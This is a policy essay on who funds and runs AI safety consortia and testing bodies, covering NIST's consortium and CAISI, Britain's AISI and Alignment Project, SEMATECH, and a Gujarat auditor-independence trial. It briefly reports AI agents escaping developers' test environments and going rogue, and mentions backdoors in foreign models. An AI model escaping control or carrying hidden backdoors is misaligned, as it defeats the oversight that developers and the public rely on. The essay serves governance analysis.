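By December 2024 the consortium had more than 290 members, who met in person for the first time at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* lists work in five areas: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. Members presented findings on a template for reporting how they manage risk, ways to test whether models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and safeguards against deliberate misuse. The consortium expected to take new applications in 2025.

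The administration changed about six weeks later. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported fears of cuts to the institute, although the incoming commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's work on AI. In early March, NIST sent members a revised research agreement. Biometric Update reported that the revision removed all references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from members' objectives. According to Smith (2025), who cites Wired, NIST told members in the new guidance to prioritize economic competitiveness and reducing "ideological bias". In June, the institute became CAISI.

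Little was then heard of the consortium. In *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, FedScoop described the next announcement, on 29 May 2026, as the first news of it in some time, and complained that NIST had not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. That criticism is slightly too harsh, since NIST had published an account of the December 2024 meeting, but one article about one meeting falls well short of open and transparent work.

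NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a broader purpose that includes innovation, adoption and promoting American AI. Six groups will now work on these subjects, according to NIST:

- early drafts of standards for testing AI systems;
- tools for assessing risks and impacts;
- gaps in the science of evaluation;
- weaknesses of generative AI that matter for intelligence analysis, such as leaks of sensitive information;
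- templates for documenting data, models and tests;
- chemical and biological security.

NIST says that it is "restarting" the last group, so the work that members presented in 2024 had evidently stopped. In July 2026 NIST said in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026". That restart date is 20 months after the Maryland meeting, which took place when the consortium was 10 months old.

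The new research agreement also restricts what members can say. They may use one approved paragraph about the consortium and repost NIST's announcements, but they must get NIST's clearance for anything longer, such as a newspaper article. A developer or researcher who thought the tests were too weak would therefore struggle to say so in public. METR has more freedom inside Anthropic, where it can at least announce that it disagrees with a redaction.

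Politics can still change what the consortium works on. In its invitation to new members, NIST says it chose some of the focus areas according to "current domestic priorities" and may change the activities again. That flexibility lets a government redirect experts to an urgent problem, but it also makes a company less willing to lend its best staff to a project that may not outlast the next election.

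### What aviation and nuclear power can teach AI developers

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, used regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories to draw four lessons from each of these two industries. They based five recommendations for AI consortia and two for national regulators on these lessons. They conclude that voluntary schemes can be important because frontier developers have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks, and because such schemes need not burden companies excessively.

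They address their advice to both the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which are in opposite corners of the table. They also address regulators, which makes sense because a government regulator worked alongside the industry's efforts in both nuclear power and aviation. But AI developers differ from airlines and nuclear operators in several ways that weaken the comparison.

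The United States has about five frontier AI developers, far fewer than it has nuclear plant operators. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can fill an inspection team with people from other plants, and American utilities in 1979 mostly served separate territories, so the visitors were rarely competitors. An inspector from a frontier AI developer would be examining a direct rival's secrets. However, members of a small group can more easily notice when another member drops out.

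AI also changes much faster. A developer that released a model every two months would release 12 between INPO-style inspections. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem (2026)*, which tests policies in a simulation, calls audits before release "a moving target" for this reason. Inspecting the company's procedures would help, because they change less often than its models, but it would miss a dangerous ability that first appeared in a model released between inspections.

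It is also harder to agree on what to measure in AI than in aviation, where a crash is obvious to everyone. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than an airworthiness standard or the outcome of a clinical trial. A consortium would have to agree on what to reduce before it could set a target like aviation's 80% reduction. It could count incidents, but a developer with better monitoring would find more of them and look worse.

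Developers have no common record of accidents to learn from. The European Commission learned about some escaped AI agents from the press in 2026, even though developers had a legal duty to report serious incidents. A confidential reporting system like aviation's would help, but CircleID points out that officials would have to decide whom secrecy is meant to protect. Keeping the details of a working attack secret protects the public, but a careless company's anonymity may protect only its reputation.

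The older industries can still serve as models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)*, a literature review, describes proposals to divide the work of implementation. Private auditors would check a developer's governance and security under public supervision, while public bodies would take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests. The review also describes researchers borrowing nuclear liability rules, including compulsory insurance. These rules may be the most useful thing to copy from the INPO example, because INPO's inspections would probably have less influence if the plants did not have to pay for each other's accidents.

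### Does the way a scheme starts decide how it ends?

People use cases like these to argue that, in general, schemes started by governments lose momentum when politics change, schemes started by industry set lenient terms, and schemes tend to fail when one side hands over to the other. The evidence for all three claims is thin, partly because of how researchers choose their cases. Simpson and colleagues, for example, studied two industries in which consortia had been key to better safety, while few people write about consortia that dissolved soon after they formed.

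Suppose governments started 20 safety consortia, industries started another 20, and four in each group succeeded. A researcher who picked two successes to study might easily pick two that industries started and advise industry to take the lead, although both groups succeeded 20% of the time. Even with a correct description of how INPO works, readers cannot tell how often other industries tried the same thing and failed.

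The AI Safety Institute Consortium is the obvious example of a government-started scheme that was vulnerable to politics. But the information-sharing centres also began with a government request, and they lasted. The difference may be who ran them. A new administration could change the consortium by sending members an amended agreement, but it could not rewrite the daily work of a centre that belonged to the banks. Relying on a government to run a scheme therefore seems riskier than having a government start it.

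Some government-run work grew after the change of administration. The institute had created a taskforce of agencies, including the departments of Defense and Energy, to test AI for national security risks. The taskforce kept expanding under CAISI and by May 2026 included more than 10 agencies, according to NIST. CAISI also signed testing agreements with three more developers. Britain's institute also moved toward security work, without a change of government. In February 2025 it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would no longer focus on bias or disinformation, Fortune reported. Politics seems to have changed what these bodies worked on more than whether they existed, and security work was the most likely to continue.

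Companies change their minds as well. Anthropic removed the pause pledge from its own policy in February 2026 without any election.

Schemes started by industry can be expected to have lenient terms when every developer has to agree to them. Suppose five developers would accept testing delays of at most 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 weeks before each release. The longest delay all five would accept is 2 weeks, which gives a total of 10 weeks. If a government drafts a voluntary scheme with a 6-week delay, only three developers join, but the total rises to 18 weeks. The government's scheme has stricter terms but leaves out the two developers that most need it. Those two may also gain enough of an advantage to make the other three leave.

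The Frontier Model Forum fits the pattern, since its agreement covers information and does not require anyone to hold back a model. INPO fits less well, since its members accept two-week inspections by outsiders. They do so because they share the cost of accidents and would struggle to get insurance elsewhere. A government's involvement from the start does not guarantee strict terms, since the 2026 Accord lets each company choose its own auditor.

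The third claim, about handovers, is the hardest to test, because a scheme can fail at a handover for reasons that were there from the beginning. The information-sharing centres began with a government request and survived the move to industry management. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip-makers, outlived its federal funding. In the other direction, South Africa's parliament put parts of a private governance code into law, and California did something similar with safety frameworks. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, sees voluntary commitments as a stage before law, which would make a handover the purpose of the scheme.

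The White House commitments of 2023 are the better warning, because the government gave nobody the job of checking them in the period before regulations took over.

A government that intends to withdraw can reduce this risk by naming its successor and setting a budget and a date before the launch, and by letting the successor see the scheme's records before the original staff leave. The 2026 Accord names no agency to check compliance, so it will need such a plan by February 2027, when the task force's 120-day window closes.

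## How much of the cost can a government pay?

A handover plan needs a budget, and the budget of a safety scheme mixes several quite different costs. Public money can pay for any of four things:

- The coordinating body, meaning the people who arrange meetings, keep records and write up what members agree.
- The research or testing that the body organises.
- Each company's own compliance costs, such as writing a safety framework, hiring an auditor or holding a model back.
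- The government's capacity to take part, including its testers, inspectors, computers and secure rooms.

A government can spend heavily on one of these and nothing on the others. In the collective action model, *s* is the public share of the cost that each developer faces, so only spending that cuts a developer's own bill raises it. A 70% subsidy for the model's five developers costs 35. Now suppose the government spends the same 35 on its own testing team, and the developers have as much work to do as before. If they all take part at a cost of 10 each, total spending rises to 85 and the government pays 41% of it, but *s* is zero. (The team may still help by showing each developer that its rivals are complying.)

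Governments have put most of their AI safety money into research and their own testers. Developers have generally had to pay their own compliance costs. For example, signatories of the White House Accord hire their own auditors, and large developers in California write their safety frameworks at their own expense.

### How to count contributions in kind

The public share includes staff, computing and other contributions in kind, which are harder to value than cash. The simplest rule is to value a contribution at what it costs the giver, not what it is worth to the recipient. If an official who earns £80,000 a year spends half the year on a scheme, the government's contribution is £40,000 plus overheads, even if a consultant would have charged five times as much.

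Computing often comes as credits, and their face value can mislead. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government will spend £100 million on an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. At face value, the public share is 33%. But the companies set the price of their own models, which may be well above the cost of running them, and the lab may not use all the credits. If it used half of them, and each pound of credit cost the companies 50p to supply, their contribution would be £50 million and the public share would be 67%. (Both halves are invented.)

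Classified information has no market price. A government has usually collected it for other reasons, so sharing it mainly adds the cost of vetting recipients, providing secure rooms and removing details that would expose a source. By that measure, a warning that prevents the theft of a developer's model weights might count for only a few thousand pounds. Describing such contributions in words beside the percentage is better than inventing a value for them. The same applies to an unreleased model that a developer lends to a government institute. Lending it costs the developer little, but the institute could not buy it elsewhere.

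Investments are different again, because an investor expects to get the money back. Only the expected loss should count as a contribution.

The public share also depends on which costs count towards the total. AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out clear rules for the Alignment Project, an alignment research fund that the institute leads. Grants cover 100% of eligible costs, which include staff, materials, software licences, computing, travel and a reasonable part of a university's overheads. They do not cover lobbying, training or equipment meant mainly for use after the project. A project with £500,000 of eligible costs that also needed £50,000 of equipment mainly for later use would therefore get 91% of its money from the fund. Other schemes could adopt similar rules, as long as they did so before the share was calculated.

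### Schemes without public money

Members fund the Frontier Model Forum, and its research fund takes no public money either. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund at more than $10 million. The money comes from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. A separate organisation, Meridian Prime, administers the grants. The latest call for proposals covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents, and closed in January 2025.

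The fund shows that rival developers will pay for some shared research without help from taxpayers. It is small, though. AISI's budget for a single year, £66 million in 2025/26, is about $88 million, or more than eight times the size of the fund. (The conversion uses the exchange rate implied by an OpenAI grant that was worth $7.5 million, or £5.6 million.)

### The Alignment Project

Governments, companies and philanthropists contribute to the Alignment Project. The UK government announced it in July 2025 with more than £15 million, plus up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (UK government, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Another £12 million followed in February 2026. The total is over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition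 to safeguard AI development*).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. In one project, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives around AI systems.

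Neither announcement gives the British government's own contribution, so the public share can only be narrowed down. Subtracting OpenAI's money sets a ceiling:

(27 − 5.6) / 27 ≈ 79%

The true share must be lower, because the AI Security Institute's list of supporters also includes Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and several other private backers. Amazon's credits reduce it further. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, describes them as an addition to the original £15 million. If the project used all the credits, the total would be £32 million and the maximum government share would fall to 67%.

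The lower bound is much less informative. Canada's AI safety institute is contributing $1 million through CIFAR, which is only about 2% of the total if the figure is in Canadian dollars. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the money will support four Canadian projects. Britain certainly pays something too, since the fund's guidance recommends a separate length for projects that AISI funds directly. Publishing how much AISI has paid would settle most of the question.

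The money may also be a one-off. In February the government promised a second round that summer, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute expects to offer other academic grants instead.

### Government testing teams

Governments alone fund the testing teams at AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, but developers still provide the models and their own engineers' time.

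In October 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned to give AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a total of £240 million. DSIT described this as enough to maintain current operations, although it was 9% less than the £66 million for 2025/26. A year later, the Treasury announced an additional £120 million in total, without an annual breakdown. If AISI spent this evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, its budget would rise to £100 million a year.

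By July 2026, AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT (2026). Its £60 million budget also pays for grants and its own research, so a developer that cites the full amount as the cost of testing models would be exaggerating.

CAISI is much smaller. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) put its funding at $11.0 million and the administration's request for fiscal year 2027 at $28.0 million. Congress was still considering that request in June, when they presented the update. Federal Budget IQ quotes a slightly lower figure, "up to $10,000,000", from the statement accompanying the 2026 budget. The difference may be existing CAISI spending.

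At the exchange rate used above, Britain planned to spend about seven times as much on AISI in 2026/27 as the United States was spending on CAISI, although most frontier developers are American. Even the requested $28 million is less than a third of the roughly $100 million a year that a draft House bill implies for compulsory testing.

Budgets elsewhere are harder to compare. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* lists initial funding of €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office, C$50 million over five years for Canada's institute and S$50 million for the centre that became Singapore's. These figures date from 2024 or earlier. The AI Office also enforces a law, so part of its budget funds work that AISI and CAISI do not do.

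British spending on the government's own capacity now extends beyond testing. The 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

### Roles and funding compared

The grid below sets the four government roles against three levels of public funding. It leaves out companies' compliance costs, because including them would move almost every publicly funded scheme into the middle column. It counts fees and levies as private money even when a government collects them, because companies pay them.

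| Role | No public funding | Partial public funding | Sole public funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Empty | Empty |
| Facilitating | Sharing cyber threats under the 2014 US antitrust guidance | Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project | Thailand's training in voluntary labour standards |
| Partnering | Empty | Britain's contribution to the Alignment Project | AISI and CAISI testing teams |
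| Mandating | FINRA | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | EU AI Office's supervision of frontier models |

Two of the empty cells are in the endorsing row, because a government that pays a noticeable part of the cost is doing more than endorsing. The third is empty because anything a partner brings to a scheme counts as a contribution in kind. A partner's share of the cost must therefore be more than zero, though it can be very small, such as one official's time for a few days a year.

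The Alignment Project appears twice because Britain and Canada play different roles in it. AISI leads the project and its scientists advise the researchers, so Britain is a partner. Canada's published contribution is money, which by itself counts as facilitating. If Canadian officials also helped run the fund, Canada would be a partner too.

The three bodies in the mandating row all enforce compulsory rules but are funded differently, so the role does little to determine the funding. US brokerage firms fund FINRA through fees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and taxpayers cover the rest. The EU created its AI Office with money from existing public budgets. For developers, though, even the EU's AI Act is an unfunded mandate, because they pay for their own risk assessments and security.

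A government can also pay for work without directing it. Researchers with Alignment Project grants keep the intellectual property they create, though they report on milestones and give the project a free licence to use the results. Canada has even less control, since its money supports research through a fund that another country's institute leads.

### Why should taxpayers pay?

The usual argument for public funding is that safety is a public good, meaning that everyone can benefit from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, explains that markets may provide too little of it because of the collective action problem, in which each company is tempted to free-ride, or benefit from safety measures that others pay for. The paper presents this as an argument for more public investment, though it does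 not recommend specific policies.

Suppose that a test for whether a model might escape human control costs 20 to develop and is worth 3 to each of five developers. None of them would pay for it alone, and even together they would gain only 15. If the test is worth another 50 to the public, it is clearly worth developing. A government contribution slightly above 5 would be enough, provided that the developers could agree to split the rest. A government that thought they would never agree might reasonably pay the full 20.

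Some safety work is what economists call a club good rather than a public good, meaning that members can share it without using it up and its owners can exclude outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is an example, because a warning about a jailbreak helps every member and the Forum can withhold it from everyone else. Members therefore have a reason to pay for the Forum themselves. Non-members can also read published research, so it gives developers no such reason to join, and the case for funding it publicly is stronger.

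Governments can free-ride as well. A method that AISI develops for detecting dangerous models would protect Canadians and Americans as much as the British taxpayers who paid for it. A government might still provide such a public good, whatever others contribute, if it had the resources and gained enough from the result. Blomquist and colleagues call such states "privileged groups", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. Britain may see itself this way, since it spends more than the United States on testing models that are mainly American.

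### Why should developers pay?

The counterargument is the polluter-pays principle that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. A chemical company pays to treat its waste even though clean rivers are a public good. If taxpayers paid instead, the company's products would look cheaper than they are. By the same reasoning, a developer that profits from a dangerous model should pay for the tests that the danger makes necessary. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that treating AI safety as a shared responsibility must not make leading developers less accountable.

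The two arguments are less opposed than they look. The first shows that somebody has to organise payment, because developers will not provide enough safety voluntarily, but it does not show that the money should come from general taxation. A government can collect the money from developers and spend it on testing.

Companies prefer public funding. *Budget Bytes*, from the British technology trade association techUK, says that techUK had asked for more money for AISI and calls the additional £120 million "a welcome win". The reason it gives is that AISI is a source of technical expertise and international influence. That may well be true, but an industry also has an interest in having taxpayers fund a service it would otherwise have to provide.

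A government that wants developers to pay has several options:

- It can charge for each test. This ties the bill to the work, but a developer could avoid the charge by refusing a voluntary test, so it suits compulsory testing better.
- It can charge every developer the same annual fee, which is simple but hard on small companies.
- It can charge in proportion to revenue or to the computing used in training. Revenue is a better guide to what a company can afford, and computing may be a better guide to how much risk it creates.
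- It can recover the cost of an investigation from the developer responsible for an incident.

The choice between a flat fee and a proportional one makes a large difference to a small developer. Suppose that five developers had to raise the $28 million requested for CAISI, and that their annual revenues were $40 billion, $20 billion, $10 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion. A flat fee would cost each of them $5.6 million. A levy of 0.035% of revenue would raise the same total, but the largest developer would pay $14 million and the smallest $0.7 million. (The revenues are invented.)

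FINRA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already impose such charges, and the European Commission charges the largest online platforms an annual fee for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. ARI's proposed fund for private verifiers would do something similar for AI.

A levy has to be compulsory, because a developer could leave a voluntary scheme that imposed one. It also works badly for risks that the companies paying it did not create. For example, CAISI's requested budget would partly fund analysis of advanced Chinese models, and it would be odd to charge OpenAI or Google for that. Taxpayers normally fund intelligence about foreign threats, and this analysis seems to be the same kind of work.

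The case for charging developers is much stronger when their own systems cause the problem. If Britain's National Agentic Security Unit spent £2 million tracing agents that had escaped from a developer's test environment, the government could charge that developer, much as it might charge a shipping company for cleaning up an oil spill. It would need legal authority, and investigators would have to establish whose agents they were. The government could offer a discount to developers that report escapes promptly, so that the charge doesn't discourage reporting.

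## What does public money change?

The choice of who pays for testing is partly a question of fairness, but it also affects how developers and testers behave. A developer may spend less of its own money once a government pays for testing. Testers may be less critical of whoever funds them, and they may have to stop testing if the funding ends.

### When public money replaces private money

Crowding out means public money replaces spending that companies would have made anyway. Suppose five developers each spend $8 million a year, or $40 million in total, testing whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. A government then puts $20 million a year into the same work.

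| What the developers do | Their own spending | Total spending | Extra testing per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend as much as before | $40 million | $60 million | $1.00 |
| Cut their spending by $12 million | $28 million | $48 million | $0.40 |
| Cut their spending by $20 million | $20 million | $40 million | None |
| Add $5 million to qualify for matching grants | $45 million | $65 million | $1.25 |

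In the second row, 60% of the public money has replaced private money. Accounts alone would not show this, because they do not record what the developers would have spent without the grant.

Public money is most likely to replace private spending when a government subsidises something that companies already do. In the collective action model, a 70% subsidy costs the public 7 for each developer, or 35 for all five. If two of them would have adopted the safety measure anyway to protect their reputations, 14 of that 35 covers costs they would have paid themselves. A government can reduce this waste by funding work that no developer has started, or by requiring recipients to keep up their own spending. To enforce that requirement, it would need to see their safety budgets.

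### What happened to research spending at SEMATECH

Fourteen American chip-makers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, in 1987, when Japanese companies were taking their customers. It developed manufacturing methods and did not sell chips. The Defense Department paid just under half of SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million a year. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff.

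Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether SEMATECH membership changed a company's total research spending, including its payments to the consortium. They used the accounts of 71 American chip companies, including six of the 14 founders, from 1970 to 1993 to compare research spending as a share of sales between members and non-members. They adjusted for each company's age, its usual level of research and industry-wide changes each year.

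Membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Using 1.4 as a rough middle figure, Irwin and Klenow calculated that members would have spent $2.5 billion on research in 1991 without the consortium. They spent $2.2 billion, about $300 million less. Since the government contributed about $100 million a year, total research spending was roughly $200 million lower than it would have been without the consortium or public money.

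That may not be a loss, even though it looks like extreme crowding out. Suppose five companies each spend 4 on solving the same problem. If they solve it once, together, for 6, they avoid duplicating work, so their spending falls from 20 to 6 and they all know as much as before. If they spend the same 6 on a joint project that solves only half the problem, their accounts look identical, but they have reduced their effort and know less.

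Irwin and Klenow favour the first explanation and model how it could work. Suppose 14 members with equal sales each pay 1% of their sales and the government matches their contributions. The consortium then spends the equivalent of 28% of one member's sales. If each dollar the consortium spends is worth *θ* dollars of a member's own research, the member can cut its own research by 28*θ*% of sales and lose nothing. Including its 1% contribution, its total spending falls by (28*θ* − 1)% of sales.

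A fall of 1.4% requires *θ* to be only about 0.086, or roughly nine cents on the dollar. Without the government's half, the same *θ* would save each member 0.2% of sales. On these assumptions, the companies would have gained from sharing research even without a subsidy, but most of their savings came from taxpayers. Irwin and Klenow conclude that sharing does not justify public funding, because companies have their own reasons to share. A subsidy would be easier to defend if it led members to do more research that also helped outsiders.

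The evidence against the explanation that members simply put less effort into research is weak. Their profits rose relative to non-members', as expected if research became cheaper, but profits would also rise for a while if members did less of it. Productivity would be a better guide, but the estimates of it were too imprecise to settle the question. Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 current and past members, and only five replied. Three reported no effect on their research spending, and two said that greater efficiency had let them spend less.

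Companies also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the accounts do not record. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later National Academies review, calls the estimated effect small and only marginally significant. That seems a little harsh, because the four main estimates are about 2.7 to 3.8 times their standard errors. But the data include only six members, so one or two companies could have strongly influenced the result. Because membership and the subsidy came together, nobody can tell from these figures what the subsidy did by itself.

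AI developers could save money in the same way by sharing the cost of designing a test. Sharing the testing itself is riskier, because a second team may find what the first missed. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on recent models list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by its American counterpart, CAISI. A developer that cut its own testing because AISI was already doing some would save money but might miss a danger. No published study appears to have measured whether developers have done this.

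### Who sets the agenda?

Contributing to a scheme does not guarantee control over it. SEMATECH's spending on projects with makers of chip-manufacturing equipment rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half of its budget. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had abandoned its original aim of developing processes for more advanced chips. Larger companies reputedly had more say over the research, and because fees were capped, the very largest paid a smaller share of their sales.

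Public funders have their own priorities. A Cato Institute critique of research subsidies cites *The Technology Pork Barrel*, in which Linda Cohen and Roger Noll argue that politicians tend to use technology programmes to reward constituents instead of correcting market failures. For AI safety, changes of government and concern about national security have been the more visible pressures.

The American institute is the clearest case. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI in June 2025, he complained of censorship and regulation and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its new tasks, which included looking for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in foreign AI systems and resisting what the administration saw as excessive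 regulation by foreign governments. But CAISI kept testing developers' models, so its mission changed less than Lutnick's language suggested.

The White House intervened more directly in April 2026, when it removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. CAISI also had little say in that summer's main decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted their export, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on that decision.

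Money was only one source of this power. The president can dismiss an agency's director whatever the agency's budget, so an outside organisation with a public grant might have more freedom than CAISI. The government could still end the grant when its priorities change.

### The Gujarat audit trial

Much better evidence exists on how payment affects the independence of findings. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors needed qualifications, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile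 factory, the most common kind.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator. They took 473 factories in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
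3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Under the new rules, they were 80% less likely to do so. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting better auditors.

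About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters accounted for the reduction. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern fits how the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. The size of the estimated reduction also depends on a few very high readings in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

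Duflo and her co-authors cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced all four together. But auditors' reported pollution levels jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own.

The team also tested roughly doubling official inspections, from two to four a year. In a preliminary analysis, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), they found that the regulator cited more factories for violations but pollution did not fall significantly. Spending more on inspectors may achieve little if inspections rarely lead to penalties.

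The central pool held money that the researchers had raised for the study. The trial therefore tested what happens when a factory stops choosing and paying its own auditor, but not whether taxpayers or factories should fund the pool.

### How far does the result apply to AI evaluators?

AI evaluators can face the same temptation. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year in profit from a developer, and a harsh report would cut its chance of getting next year's contract from 90% to 50%. That report would cost it $400,000 in expected profit. If someone else assigns the work and pays for it, the evaluator can report honestly without losing that money.

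But nobody has measured how often AI evaluators report falsely, and the problem may be smaller than it was in Gujarat. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so it has little to gain from skimping on measurements. It needs access from developers, which a central pool of money cannot provide. Assigning evaluators at random would help only if developers had to admit the evaluator they were assigned.

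Re-inspection would also be harder than it was for the engineering colleges, which measured the same pollutants at the same places with standard methods. A second evaluator could repeat some tests on a saved copy of the AI model, with the same safeguards switched off, but two competent teams can still disagree about what a result means. A bonus for matching the second team might therefore reward agreement more than accuracy.

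The Gujarat factories cleaned up because honest reports could lead to penalties. An honest report on an American developer under the White House Accord has no legal consequence, although customers and recruits may react to it. The result on honesty therefore seems more likely to carry over to AI developers than the result on pollution, at least where no regulator acts on the findings. Legal penalties also need to be enforced. In both groups of factories, roughly three in ten submitted no audit in a given year, often without punishment.

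### Proposals for paying evaluators

Some proposals try to limit conflicts of interest while leaving how auditors are paid largely unchanged. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and restrictions on selling other services to a company under audit. Lead auditors should not own shares in that company, and other team members should disclose any they own. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 analysis of cooperation and is one of the best-known advocates of independent audits, has since founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for them (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

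Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but the evaluator still has a reason to please the client. Gujarat's limit on consecutive audits left that incentive in place, because an auditor known for leniency could find work at other factories.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an arrangement closer to the trial's, in which developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors and rotate them between companies. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

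| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Can a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Not legally |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer | The developer in some cases, but not METR's | Yes |
| AI Assessment Fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Yes, unless a law compels it |
| AISI and CAISI | Each government has one institute | Taxpayers | Yes |

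The fund would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient assessor, but the industry as a whole could still reduce its contributions if the assessors became too critical, unless the levy were compulsory. If contributions were based on capital spending, a developer that rents its computers would also pay less than one that builds its own data centres. A levy on revenue would avoid this difference.

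Direct public funding replaces the developer's money entirely, but it makes the institute depend on officials, who may also prefer to keep some findings private. In June 2026, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. They also had it remove an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models, but the public could no longer see the results.

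Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities could help an attacker, but that does not explain why CAISI could not publish a summary. In November CAISI was still not publishing, and two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) quotes critics who fear that this could politicise the findings, while others hope it will bring the institute more influence and money.

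A government could protect its institute much as the researchers protected auditors in Gujarat. A law could give the director a fixed term, require the institute to publish a summary of each assessment by a set date, and let an outside body recheck a sample. Officials could still keep dangerous details secret, but they would have to justify each omission.

### Surviving budget cuts and elections

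A stable budget is a poor sign that an institute is stable if officials can change everything else about it. CAISI received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its budget stayed the same through a change of president, but its name, leadership and freedom to publish did not. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. By November the government had renamed the institute again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent head.

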